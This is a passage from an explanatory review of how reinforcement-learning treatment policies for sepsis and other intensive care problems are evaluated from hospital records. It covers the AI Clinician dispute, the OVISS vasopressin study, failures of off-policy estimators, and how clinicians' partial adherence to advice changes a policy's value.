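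Concordance analysis would not give the effect of offering advice even if it adjusted perfectly for severity. It compares patients for whom A equalled R with patients for whom it did not, whereas the effect of offering advice is the average of Y(D) minus the average of Y(A). Suppose that the recommended treatment lowers mortality by 5 percentage points, that half of patients already receive it, and that advice persuades doctors to switch to it for a fifth of the rest. Advice would then lower mortality by 0.5 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.5 points. This calculation assumes that the patients whose doctors switch benefit as much as the others, and that doctors respond to advice only by switching to the recommended treatment or by changing nothing. Sivaraman and colleagues had to add an experiment to their retrospective estimate to observe D.

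### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues published a long critique, *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, in February 2019. The developers replied the following month in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

Jeter and colleagues pointed out that, in the original paper's own results, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. The developers replied that when weighted importance sampling is used to evaluate such a policy, it includes only patients who received no drugs, and these are the healthiest. They said this did not explain the AI's high score, because a bias towards untreated patients would have led the AI to recommend no drugs, and it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This is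 a fair answer to the specific charge, but the developers had accepted that their estimator could rank an absurd policy above the doctors because of which patients it included, and they used the same estimator for the AI.

The critics also argued that the evaluation favored the AI in hard cases. When a patient died despite good care, the death counted against the doctors, but not against the AI if it had recommended something else. The developers replied that the method is uninformative wherever the two policies differ, and that they saw no sign of a preference for less sick patients. Weighting can correct for such a bias only if the records show how sick patients were and enough of the sickest were treated as the policy recommends, but few will have treatment that matches it over 18 steps.

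Jeter and colleagues then rebuilt the system with one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. Their best policy had an estimated value of about 40, compared with 15 to 20 for the doctors, but for one patient it recommended no treatment during several hours of low blood pressure. The developers objected that this was a different model, trained on a fraction of the data, and that a single "cherry-picked" patient proves nothing. They added that the patient's own doctors had tolerated very low pressure for more than 10 hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, so some outside factor probably explained the case. The example is indeed weak evidence about the original AI Clinician, but the outside factor they proposed would be an unmeasured confounder.

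On concordance, the critics pointed out that a patient who received 800 ml more fluid than the AI recommended may have been sicker to begin with. They also noted that giving up to 1.2 litres less than recommended seemed to make no difference to mortality in the Philips hospitals but to nearly double it in Boston. The developers attributed the difference partly to the small Boston test group of 3,417 patients and partly to real uncertainty about whether restricting fluid does harm. They did not answer the point about severity, but they disclosed a flaw the critics had not raised. They had averaged the gaps between each patient's actual and recommended doses, so a litre too much followed by a litre too little counted as a match. The curves looked different when they added up the absolute gaps instead.

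The remaining objections mostly concern the design of the model:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Four-hour steps are too long. Blood pressure can fall, a doctor can start a vasopressor and the pressure can recover within one step, so the AI may learn to give the drug at normal pressure. | Four hours is coarse, but it was a compromise with the available data. Later versions may use shorter steps. |
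| Scoring only survival gives the AI no direct reason to correct low blood pressure. | Trials of different pressure targets found no difference in mortality, and improving short-term measurements can worsen survival. |
| The paper gave no evidence that the model of patients' responses fitted the data. | Simulated patients treated by the doctors' policy had a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. |
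| Only 2.3% of the Philips data reached the final analysis. | Many hospitals did not record infusions reliably, so leaving them out was the cautious choice. |
| A ranking of influential variables does not explain any individual recommendation. | True, but its purpose was to compare the two policies overall. |

In the simulation, the model reproduced the average results of the doctors' own treatment, which is a weaker test than predicting the results of treatment they seldom gave. The developers reported that doctors chose the AI's recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, doctors chose it 5% of the time or less, so a single matching step multiplies a patient's weight by about 20 or more. The developers also wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device and that it might have learned some wrong decisions.

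### The shadow-mode and bedside studies

Imperial next planned two studies in British hospitals. The first, XP1, received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022. According to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, the system would run in "shadow mode" at two hospital trusts, as in a silent trial. Off-duty intensive care doctors would also act as reviewers, choosing doses before and after seeing the AI's dose and rating it from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The target was 15 participants, according to the registry entry reproduced in Syfrah (2022). This design can produce a version of D, but from doctors who are not responsible for the patient.

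XP2, which Imperial registered in 2023, would use the system at the bedside in four intensive care units, with a target of 64 participants. According to the entry that Syfrah (2023) reproduces, doctors would see the recommendation in real time and say whether they would change their prescription, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give the AI's dose automatically. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the study as preparation for a large randomised trial and refers to XP1 as already done. XP2 has no comparison group, so it could show whether doctors use the system but not whether patients benefit.

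Neither study appears to have published results as of December 2026, and the registry entries date from 2023. Researchers have meanwhile published experiments with the system, including *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, in which doctors saw the doses it recommended for patients from past records.

### OVISS: when to start vasopressin

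A newer study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), addressed a narrower question and adjusted its concordance analysis for confounding. Doctors treating septic shock usually begin with the vasopressor norepinephrine. Guidelines suggest considering a second drug, vasopressin, if blood pressure stays low, but there is little evidence on when to start it. OVISS used data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to train a rule for when to start vasopressin, then evaluated the rule on 628 more patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from 227 others.

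The records covered up to 120 hours after the onset of shock, in one-hour steps. A patient's state combined fixed characteristics, such as age, with 14 hourly features. These included the norepinephrine dose, the blood level of lactate (which rises when tissues lack oxygen) and the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure from 0 to 24. Each hour, the rule could recommend starting vasopressin or waiting.

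The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review for intensive care clinicians, lists the scores. Death subtracted 20 points, and each hour survived added one. Lower lactate, recovery from low blood pressure and a lower norepinephrine dose each added one point, and a lower SOFA score added three. The researchers trained the rule with fitted Q-iteration, which works like fitted Q-evaluation except that it calculates each label using the best available treatment at the next step instead of the one a given policy would choose.

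The resulting rule started vasopressin in far more patients than doctors did, and in patients who were less ill:

| 10,217 patients in the 227 other hospitals | Doctors | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median hours since onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Median SOFA score at the start | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

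Under weighted importance sampling, the rule scored an estimated 31 points higher than the doctors (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). Among the 628 California patients, it scored 15 points higher (−48 to 129). These points are hard to translate into patients' interests. The Bottom Line notes that the scores for death and survival time are the same for a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours and one who dies there after 44, because 44 − 20 = 24.

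Overlap is also a problem. The rule would have given vasopressin to 8,884 patients and doctors gave it to 3,186, so at least 5,698 patients never received a drug the rule would have given them. The rule and the doctors both started it in 2,362 patients, but in the same hour in only 338 of them (14%). The Bottom Line adds that fitted Q-iteration can select treatments that doctors never gave in a particular state, and that the researchers included no penalty for this.

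For the concordance analysis, Kalimouttou and colleagues compared the rule with the doctor's decisions hour by hour, so an hour in which both waited counted as a match. They weighted patients to balance recorded differences between those whose treatment matched the rule and those whose treatment didn't. Concordance was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). It was also associated with lower odds of needing a machine to replace kidney function (0.47), but the odds of needing a ventilator were the same (1.00).

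The adjustment makes this much stronger evidence than the AI Clinician's curves, but it covers only what the records contain. They left out the source of the infection and how soon doctors dealt with it, for example by draining an abscess. To gauge how much such gaps might matter, the researchers calculated an E-value, the strength an unmeasured factor would need to explain the whole association. With a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

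E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

When deaths are common, analysts approximate the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio. Here that is √0.81 = 0.9, or 1.11 when inverted, which gives an E-value of 1.46. An unrecorded factor could therefore account for the result if it had a risk ratio of 1.46 with both concordance and death, after adjustment for everything in the model. The E-value for the upper confidence limit of 0.91 is only 1.27, so a weaker factor could make the result statistically insignificant. Among patients this ill, late control of an infection could plausibly have an effect of that size.

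The researchers also looked for associations that should not exist. They found no significant link between concordance and whether a patient died in an odd or even hour (odds ratio 1.17, 0.94 to 1.44). This kind of test can expose some errors in the analysis, but not confounding by severity, because sicker patients are no more likely to die in odd hours.

Other checks weakened the main result. Adding hospital and unit characteristics in the largest group of patients gave an odds ratio of 0.87 (interval 0.75 to 1.01). Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 gave 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). The results were also not statistically significant with two-hour steps or with equal weights for the parts of the score. Two-hour steps might hide some of a real benefit, but the finding depends so much on the analyst's choices that it is a weak basis for giving vasopressin to nearly three times as many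 patients.

Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that confounding may have obscured the true effects, and call for randomised trials before the rule is used at the bedside. A trial that randomised patients to different thresholds for starting vasopressin would address the confounding, but it would not show how often doctors would start the drug when the rule recommended it.

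## Tests of whether retrospective estimates can be trusted

Researchers have tested off-policy evaluation on simulated patients, for whom they can calculate the true value of any policy. They have also tested it on absurd policies, such as choosing doses at random, and have redone published analyses to look for errors. The methods failed many of these tests, usually because an assumption behind the formulas did not hold.

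### Unmeasured confounding

In the example of 100 patients with severe sepsis, doctors gave a drug to 20, of whom 12 survived, and 40 of the other 80 survived. Suppose the drug does nothing, and that 55 of the patients are robust, with a 70% chance of surviving, while 45 are frail, with a 30% chance. Doctors can tell them apart at the bedside but don't record the difference, and they treat 15 robust patients and 5 frail ones. We would expect 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12 survivors among the treated and 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 40 = 40 among the rest, as in the records. The estimated value of treating everyone is still 60%, but the true value is 52%, the same as that of current care. The same totals also fit the earlier split into sicker and less sick patients, where the true value was 72%, so no calculation on these totals can distinguish a useless drug from one that, if given to everyone, would save 20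 more lives per 100 patients than current care.

Over a series of decisions, a much weaker tendency can cause a larger error. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a drug that has no effect. Suppose half of all patients will survive whatever happens, and at each step doctors give the drug to 55% of these patients and 45% of the others. Of the patients treated at the first step, 55% survive. Among those treated at all 18 steps, survivors outnumber deaths by (0.55/0.45)¹⁸, or about 37 to 1. Weighted importance sampling would estimate that 97% of patients survive if always treated, when the true figure is 50%, and more data would not correct the error.

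Even when severity is recorded, it can distort an estimate if the analysis does not fully adjust for it. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* gives an example from stroke care. It analysed 44,894 patients from South Korean hospitals and trained policies to choose among six options for preventing another stroke, such as an anticoagulant with a statin. The main score was based on disability after three months, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), with each point worth 0.167. Fitted Q-evaluation put the policy's value 0.0069 above the doctors' (95% confidence interval 0.0001 to 0.014), or about 4% of a point on the disability scale. When the score also penalised early worsening, the gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Importance sampling could not be used to check these estimates because its effective sample size was only about 94.

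The study then predicted each patient's disability from information available before treatment, and scored patients on the difference between their actual and predicted disability. The gain fell to 0.0033. After a similar correction for early worsening, it was 0.0025 (−0.002 to 0.007). With disability after one year as the outcome, the correction reduced a gain of 0.0133 to −0.0004. According to the study, the original score largely reflected how ill patients were on arrival. Sicker patients received more intensive treatment and had worse outcomes, and part of this pattern appeared in the estimate as a benefit of the policy.

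Correcting the score for a patient's initial condition shifts every policy's value by the same amount, so it cannot change the true difference between a policy and the doctors' own. If the estimated difference changes, the regression had probably not adjusted fully for severity. The corrected score also left out an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, and this may account for some of the fall. None of the gains was large enough to matter much to patients.

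The gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37. An E-value that large normally means that only an extremely strong unrecorded factor could explain the gain away, but it doesn't account for poor adjustment for recorded factors, which here included severity. The study also calculated its E-value from the gain divided by its standard error, so even a tiny gain gets a large E-value if the estimate is precise.

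### Too little overlap

*Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis records from MIMIC-III, using different algorithms, estimators and scores. It includes crude policies that many earlier studies had left out, such as giving random doses or giving everyone the maximum dose. One score subtracts up to a point at each step for abnormal vital signs and another point for death, so values closer to zero are better. The last four policies in the table come from standard learning algorithms, three of which are designed to avoid treatments that are rare in the data.

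| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors (observed average −4.39) | – | – |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −1.54 |

Under weighted importance sampling, random doses scored higher than the doctors and three of the four learned policies. Under the doubly robust estimator, giving everyone the maximum dose scored higher than the same three learned policies, and every policy in the table, including giving no drugs at all, scored far above the doctors. These warning signs would not have appeared in a study that compared only its own policy with the doctors'.

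Gottesman and colleagues had found a similar problem six years earlier. Under one weighted estimator, never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy they tested. As in the AI Clinician dispute, the estimator counted only untreated patients, who were less ill than the rest.

Gottesman and colleagues also plotted concordance curves like the AI Clinician's for the absurd policies. Mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses matched those of a learned policy, but the curves for random doses and no treatment had the same shape. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. A few patients received doses so large that, on the same scale, all but the highest dose category looked close to zero. The curves therefore mostly showed that patients who received large doses were more likely to die.

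Sparse data led Gottesman and colleagues' policies to undertreat the sickest patients, as described earlier, but it can also lead a policy to overtreat. In *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), Ji, Oberst and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and looked for states where it recommended aggressive treatment that doctors rarely gave. In one state, most measurements were normal, and doctors usually gave 30 ml of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. The rebuilt policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor. Only six patients in the training data had received that treatment, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 148 (92%) survived. If the recommended treatment had the same survival rate, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time (0.92⁶).

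One patient in this state was recovering well from heart bypass surgery, and her doctors were giving her diuretics to remove fluid. The policy would have restarted fluids and vasopressors at higher doses. Ji and her co-authors also looked at the 100 states where doctors had chosen the recommended treatment least often, an average of about six times per state. The policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 of these states, but the doctors' most common choice included no vasopressor in 99 of them.

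An algorithm that chooses treatments by highest average survival tends to select ones that only a few patients received and that did well by chance, so its own predictions of its policy's value are too high. In the stroke registry, these predictions were 5 to 131 times as large as the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation.

### Errors in the behaviour policy

Importance weights also depend on how well the analyst estimates the probability of doctors choosing each treatment. In *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of estimation errors in a simple 15-step navigation task where they knew the true probabilities. An average error of 0.06 in the probabilities could change the estimated value of a policy by more than 50%.

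Nobody knows the true probability that a doctor would give a sepsis patient each treatment, so the researchers compared each model's predictions with how doctors had treated similar patients in a separate group. They measured error as the share of predicted probability that would have to move to other treatments to match what those doctors did. For a neural network, the error was 21% among the least ill patients and 43% among the most ill, for whom there were fewer records. For a nearest-neighbour model, which counts what doctors did for the most similar past patients, the errors in those groups were 13% and 20%.

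This comparison is biased towards the nearest-neighbour model, because the benchmark was itself an average over similar patients. The model also did better in a fairer test, in which Raghu and colleagues split the patients into two groups and used the records of one to estimate the known average score of the other. The mean squared error was 2.0 to 2.5 with the nearest-neighbour model and 4.0 to 4.7 with the neural network. With a doubly robust estimator, the choice of model made almost no difference, because most of the error came from the outcome predictions.

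Analysts can partly check their weights by comparing the weighted patients with the whole group on characteristics recorded at admission, such as age. If the weights are right, the two sets of averages should differ only by chance. The check loses power over long stays, because a few patients then have almost all the weight and chance alone can produce large differences.

### States and time steps

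Researchers who use a table of states have to decide which patients belong in the same state. Gottesman and colleagues repeatedly sorted the same sepsis patients into 100 states, changing only the random starting point of the clustering algorithm. On average, the resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%. Unless the choice of treatment hardly matters, these policies cannot all be close to the best one.

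Most studies also divide a patient's stay into equal periods, often of four hours, although doctors act when the patient's condition calls for it. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) tested the effect of this division with a simulator of type 1 diabetes. Averaging the data over two-hour periods turned short bursts of insulin into gradual changes. In one case, it made an increase in insulin appear to come before the meal that had prompted it.

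Policies trained on the averaged data did no better than the policy that generated the data, and some did worse. Fitted Q-evaluation still predicted 1.5- to 3-fold improvements because it used the same distorted data. Its predictions were reasonably accurate when the researchers kept the original, irregular intervals. They recommend methods that account for the time between decisions, but few clinical studies use them. Their clinical test covered only insulin and had far fewer measurements per patient than a sepsis study, so the size of the error in sepsis is unknown.

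Ji and colleagues found another problem with how their reconstruction of the AI Clinician handled time. The data ended after 20 four-hour steps, and the model counted everyone still in intensive care at that point as if their stay had ended. Fitting this pattern made the model overestimate the chance of a stay ending at every earlier step. The model also recorded only the highest vasopressor dose in each step, so a patient who came off the drug early in the last step seemed to leave while still receiving it. Among real patients who left and survived, 4.9% had received a vasopressor in their last step, compared with 52.8% in stays simulated under the AI's policy. When the AI Clinician's developers tested their model, they compared the average length of simulated and real stays, but Ji and colleagues note that an average can hide errors in how the lengths are distributed.

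The researchers found these errors by comparing simulated stays with the patients' medical notes. One patient had died of lung disease that included advanced cancer, but he survived in all five simulations, in which the only treatments were fluids and vasopressors. This kind of review takes clinicians' time and covers only a few cases. It can show that a model is implausible, but a model that passes may still give a wrong estimate.

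### Bounds under limited confounding

An analyst can set a limit on unmeasured confounding, rather than assume there is none, and calculate the range of values for the policy that would fit the records. Namkoong and colleagues express the limit as Γ (gamma). Among patients who look the same in the records, one patient's odds of receiving the drug can be at most Γ times another's. If Γ is 1, there is no unmeasured confounding.

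Of the 100 patients, 20 received the drug. Of these, 12 survived and 8 died, so their odds of survival were 1.5. If the other 80 had also received the drug, their odds would have been between 1.5/Γ and 1.5 × Γ. With Γ = 1.5, the lower limit is 1, which means 50% survival, or 40 of the 80. So if doctors had treated everyone, at least 12 + 40 = 52 of the 100 patients would have survived.

| Γ | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
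|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 1.2 | 56% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 52% | 67% |
| 2 | 46% | 72% |
| 3 | 39% | 77% |

The value of current care is 52%, so the records support the drug only if Γ is below 1.5. In the version with robust and frail patients, Γ is 3, because the odds of treatment were 15/40 for robust patients and 5/40 for frail ones. The table leaves out chance error, which is large with only 20 treated patients.

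The range widens very quickly if an unrecorded factor can affect every decision in a series. Namkoong and colleagues therefore developed a method for cases where it affects only one known decision. Their example is the decision whether to give a sepsis patient antibiotics on arrival. They assume that staff then follow standard rules based on recorded measurements.

A test of the method on a sepsis simulator with up to five steps compared policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. The true Γ was 5, and the method could show that giving antibiotics was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. A simpler bound, which multiplies or divides each patient's weight by Γ, could show this only up to 1.75.

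These bounds depend on Γ, which nobody can estimate from the records, so Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking doctors what value is plausible. The restriction to one decision is also hard to defend for fluids and vasopressors, since doctors adjust both throughout a stay and may react to unrecorded signs each time. The method still uses importance weights, so it needs good overlap, and Namkoong and colleagues found that poor overlap became a problem beyond about 10 steps.

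### Intervals for rarely used treatments

A range can also replace a single estimate when there is too little data on a treatment. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examines ICU-Sepsis, a public simulator built from MIMIC-III records that researchers use to compare treatment policies. The simulator has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, but only 2,238 of the 17,825 state-treatment combinations occurred more than 20 times in the records. For the other 87%, what happens next in the simulator is made up.

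The default rule assumes that a rare treatment works like the average of the more common ones in that state. Another rule assumes that the patient dies. Under the default rule, survival is 78% with both random treatment and the doctors' policy. Under the other rule, it is 1% with random treatment and 42% with the doctors' policy. The doctors' figure falls so far because they also sometimes chose treatments that were rare in a given state.

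Alif and colleagues propose reporting both results as the ends of an interval. The lower limit, which assumes death, is always valid, but the upper limit, which uses the default rule, is valid only if rare treatments are no better than the common ones. One policy is then better than another if its lower limit is above the other's upper limit.

Many published rankings would fail this test. With the assumption about rare treatments, the intervals settled 46.3% of the comparisons that depended on those treatments, compared with 6.6% without it. Allowing rare treatments just a tenth of their largest possible hidden benefit reduced the share settled from 46.3% to 24.9%. Without the assumption, none of 19 policies was certain to beat the doctors' policy or even random treatment.

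The intervals account only for missing treatments. The researchers checked them on a simulator whose true outcomes they knew. All 152,237 conclusions were correct when the researchers supplied the true effects of the common treatments, but 10.6% were wrong when they estimated those effects from simulated hospital records. In a further test that left diabetes out of the patient's state, 43.7% were wrong. Confidence intervals that fully allowed for the estimation error covered at least 94% of the possible range and settled no comparisons.

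### Policies close to current practice

A policy is easier to evaluate when it stays close to what doctors already do. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to consider only treatments that doctors have used often enough, and to keep new policies similar to current practice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, took this approach to low blood pressure in intensive care. From the records of 15,653 stays, they identified 19 situations in which doctors had treated similar patients differently. The options were fluids, a vasopressor, both or neither. Their policies made recommendations only in these situations and otherwise followed common practice.

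The researchers trained three versions: one to raise blood pressure, one to lower the predicted risk of death and one to increase survival. The effective sample sizes were between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. All three versions had higher estimated values than the doctors' policy. The trade-off is that they recommend much less change. They do not cover doses or care outside the 19 situations, and they cannot be used to discover a treatment that doctors seldom use.

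A large effective sample size does not protect against confounding. In the two situations with the most severe low blood pressure, two of the three versions recommended no treatment, although doctors were divided. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may have seen no way to save some of these patients. If untreated patients differed from treated ones in unrecorded ways, the comparison could be wrong in either direction.

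Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, made the trade-off adjustable. They used a decision tree to group patients by how doctors had treated them, then built policies from the most common treatments in each group. The table gives their results for sepsis, with scores converted to survival rates, and the highest estimates are based on the least data.

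| Policy | Estimated survival | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 87% | 64 |
| One of the three most common | 88% | 629 |
| The one of those three with the best past outcomes | 93% | 7 |
| Four policies from learning algorithms | 84–95% | 2–19 |
| Random treatment | 99% | 2 |

Even the estimated gains of one or two percentage points for the policies based on common treatments may be too high. Doctors often have a reason for giving an unusual treatment, such as a complication, so the patients who received the usual one may have been easier to treat.

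When a policy allows three treatments, clinicians still have to choose among them. Matsson and colleagues calculated the value of such a policy by assuming that clinicians would choose among the treatments in the same proportions as before. Their records cannot show whether clinicians would still do so after seeing a list of recommendations.

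## What theory says when clinicians may reject or change the advice

Any estimate of a policy's value when offered to clinicians needs either data on how they respond to advice or an assumption about it, like the one Matsson and colleagues made. A small example shows how much the estimate depends on that response.

Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 patients. The advice is right for 70 of them, of whom 80% survive if the doctor follows it and 60% if the doctor rejects it. It is wrong for the other 30, of whom 50% survive if the doctor follows it and 70% if the doctor rejects it. A doctor who rejects the advice gives the treatment the patient would have had without it. If doctors always follow the advice, 56 + 15 = 71 patients survive. If they never do, 42 + 21 = 63 survive, the same as under current care. The table shows three groups of doctors who each follow 60 of the 100 recommendations.

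| How doctors respond | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 60% | 60% | 67.8% |
| They reject most of the wrong advice | 75% | 25% | 72.0% |
| They accept most of the wrong advice | 45% | 95% | 63.6% |

The second group does better than the AI would alone, and the third does hardly better than doctors who have no AI. Each recommendation that doctors follow adds 0.2 survivors on average if it is right and subtracts 0.2 if it is wrong. A hospital's adherence rate alone is therefore almost no evidence of whether the system helps. At 60% adherence, survival could be anywhere from 63% to 75%. Doctors who followed only 40 recommendations, all of them right, would achieve 71% survival, the same as doctors who followed all 100.

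The missing quantity is a covariance, which measures whether doctors tend to follow the advice that helps:

value when offered = value of current care + adherence rate × average gain from following + covariance of following and gain.

Following the advice adds 8 percentage points on average, so the first two terms give 63 + 0.6 × 8 = 67.8 for every group. The covariance is zero for the first group, +4.2 points for the second and −4.2 for the third.

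### The response rule

The general formula allows for more than two treatments and for advice adaptation. Let s be the patient's recorded state and u whatever the doctor knows that the record leaves out. The policy π(r | s) is the probability that the AI recommends r. The response rule ρ(a | s, u, r) is the probability that the doctor gives treatment a after seeing that recommendation, and μ(s, u, a) is the average outcome of treatment a for such patients. Then

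value when offered = average over patients of Σᵣ Σₐ π(r | s) × ρ(a | s, u, r) × μ(s, u, a).

The value if the advice is always followed is given by the same formula, with ρ equal to 1 when a = r and 0 otherwise. The two values are therefore equal under full compliance. They can also be equal by coincidence, if the effects of good and bad overrides cancel out. In the example, doctors who followed 63 pieces of right advice and 23 pieces of wrong advice would also have 71 survivors.

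Engineers use similar formulas for other kinds of advice. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) assigns each action a driver might take a probability that depends on the recommended acceleration and the traffic.

The formula assumes that advice affects patients only by changing their treatment. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that this assumption fails if a recommendation also changes how someone carries out a decision, including when they act or how much effort they put in. For example, a doctor might come to the bedside sooner after an alarming recommendation, which could help the patient even if the doses stayed the same.

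### When the best policy is the wrong advice

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe their mixture of advice and old habits with a single number, θ (theta), the probability that the doctor follows the advice at each step:

policy in effect = θ × advised policy + (1 − θ) × current policy.

They illustrate the danger with an artificial five-state problem that can be read as a choice between an established treatment and a new one. The established treatment leads to a good outcome, with a total score of 0.50. The new one adds a small early benefit and then leads to the same outcome, for a total of 0.55, but only if the doctor follows it up correctly. Doctors' usual follow-up would bring the new treatment's total down to −0.45, but this does no harm at present because they never use that treatment.

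The best policy is the new treatment with the correct follow-up. Suppose the AI recommends it and doctors follow each piece of advice 60% of the time. Then 40% of patients get the established treatment, 36% get the new one with the correct follow-up, and 24% get the new one with the wrong follow-up. The average score is

0.40 × 0.50 + 0.36 × 0.55 + 0.24 × (−0.45) = 0.29.

The advice has made care much worse than before, although following it fully would have made care better. It improves on current practice only if adherence is above 95%, and below that level the hospital would do better to recommend the established treatment. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, at any adherence level strictly between 0 and 100%, recommending the best policy can do worse than current practice by an arbitrarily large amount, depending on the problem.

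Partial adherence can also help. In a second version of the problem, the doctors' own follow-up is better than the one the AI recommends. The average score is 0.77 at 60% adherence, 0.55 if doctors always follow the advice, and 0.50 if they never do.

Their remedy is to take adherence into account when choosing the advice. In each state, the system recommends the treatment r that maximises

θ × (expected score after r) + (1 − θ) × (expected score after the usual treatment),

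where both expected scores assume that doctors will follow later advice only with probability θ. A computer can solve this as easily as the ordinary problem. If the model of patients, the current policy and θ are all correct, the resulting advice never does worse than current practice. When θ is uncertain, planning for the lowest plausible adherence gives the best guaranteed result.

How much this matters depends on doctors' existing habits. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet tested a simplified model in which a patient moves between five levels of illness and death, and doctors choose a low, medium or high dose of a drug. The score rewards survival and penalises higher doses. If doctors followed every recommendation, the best policy would be a low dose in the two mildest states and a high dose in the other three. Recommending this policy to doctors who usually give everyone a low dose loses up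 to 6.52% of the score that advice adjusted for partial adherence would achieve. The largest loss is 0.97% if they usually give a medium dose, and close to zero if they usually give a high dose. These losses are much smaller than in the five-state example, so partial adherence does not always call for different advice.

The adjustment is also unnecessary in this model if decisions don't affect the patient's later states, because a doctor who ignores one recommendation then can't make the next one worse. Fluids and vasopressors don't meet this condition, because each dose affects the patient's need for the next.

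The model's main weakness is that it uses a single number, θ, to describe how doctors respond to advice. With θ at 60%, it would predict 67.8% survival for all three groups of doctors in the table. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also allow θ to vary with the patient's state, since doctors may be more cautious about advice on critically ill patients. But θ can't vary with information that only the doctor has. The model also doesn't cover doctors who adapt the advice, because it assumes they give either the recommended treatment or the usual one.

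### Advice for doctors who choose when to comply

If doctors have information of their own, the best treatment policy can be the wrong one to recommend, even for a single decision. McLaughlin and Spiess study a yes-or-no decision on which the system can recommend either option or make no recommendation. Doctors could respond in eight possible patterns, some of them perverse, such as treating a patient only when advised not to. McLaughlin and Spiess exclude the perverse patterns by assuming that a recommendation can move a decision towards the recommended option but never away from it. The response in each case then depends on what the doctor would decide without a recommendation and whether the doctor would comply with one.

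Under this assumption, advice to treat affects only patients whom the doctor would treat if advised to but would otherwise leave untreated. The system should recommend treatment if it would help these patients on average. Ordinary policy learning instead uses the average effect among all patients who look the same in the records, and the two averages can have opposite signs.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested this with an online hiring game in which 1,083 people each made 25 decisions. Participants knew which role an applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. All engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. A "predictive" algorithm recommended hiring if at least half of all applicants of that personality type were good. A "complementary" algorithm left engineering applicants out of this calculation,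 on the assumption that participants would hire them anyway. The two algorithms' recommendations differed for only one of the five personality types.

| Algorithm | Correct if always followed | Correct decisions by participants | Advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | 76% | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Complementary | 72% | 81.6% | 25.6% |

The complementary algorithm would have done worse than the predictive one if always followed, and participants rejected its advice more often, yet it led to the best decisions. Anyone choosing between the two by their value if always followed, or by adherence, would have picked the wrong one. Participants rejected a fifth of the predictive algorithm's advice and did about as well as if they had followed all of it, because their good and bad overrides cancelled out.

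A treatment system built on the same principle would set aside patients whom doctors already know how to treat and fit its advice to the rest. But doctors rarely have as clear a signal of when to override as participants in the game did. Those participants could see a chart of exactly how role and personality type related to ability, and every engineer was a good hire.

McLaughlin and Spiess also derive a cautious rule for designers who only have data on decisions doctors made without advice. For a given type of patient, the system recommends treatment if the patients doctors leave untreated would benefit from it on average. It recommends against treatment if the patients doctors treat would do better without it. If both conditions hold, it gives the advice with the larger expected benefit. If neither holds, it gives no advice.

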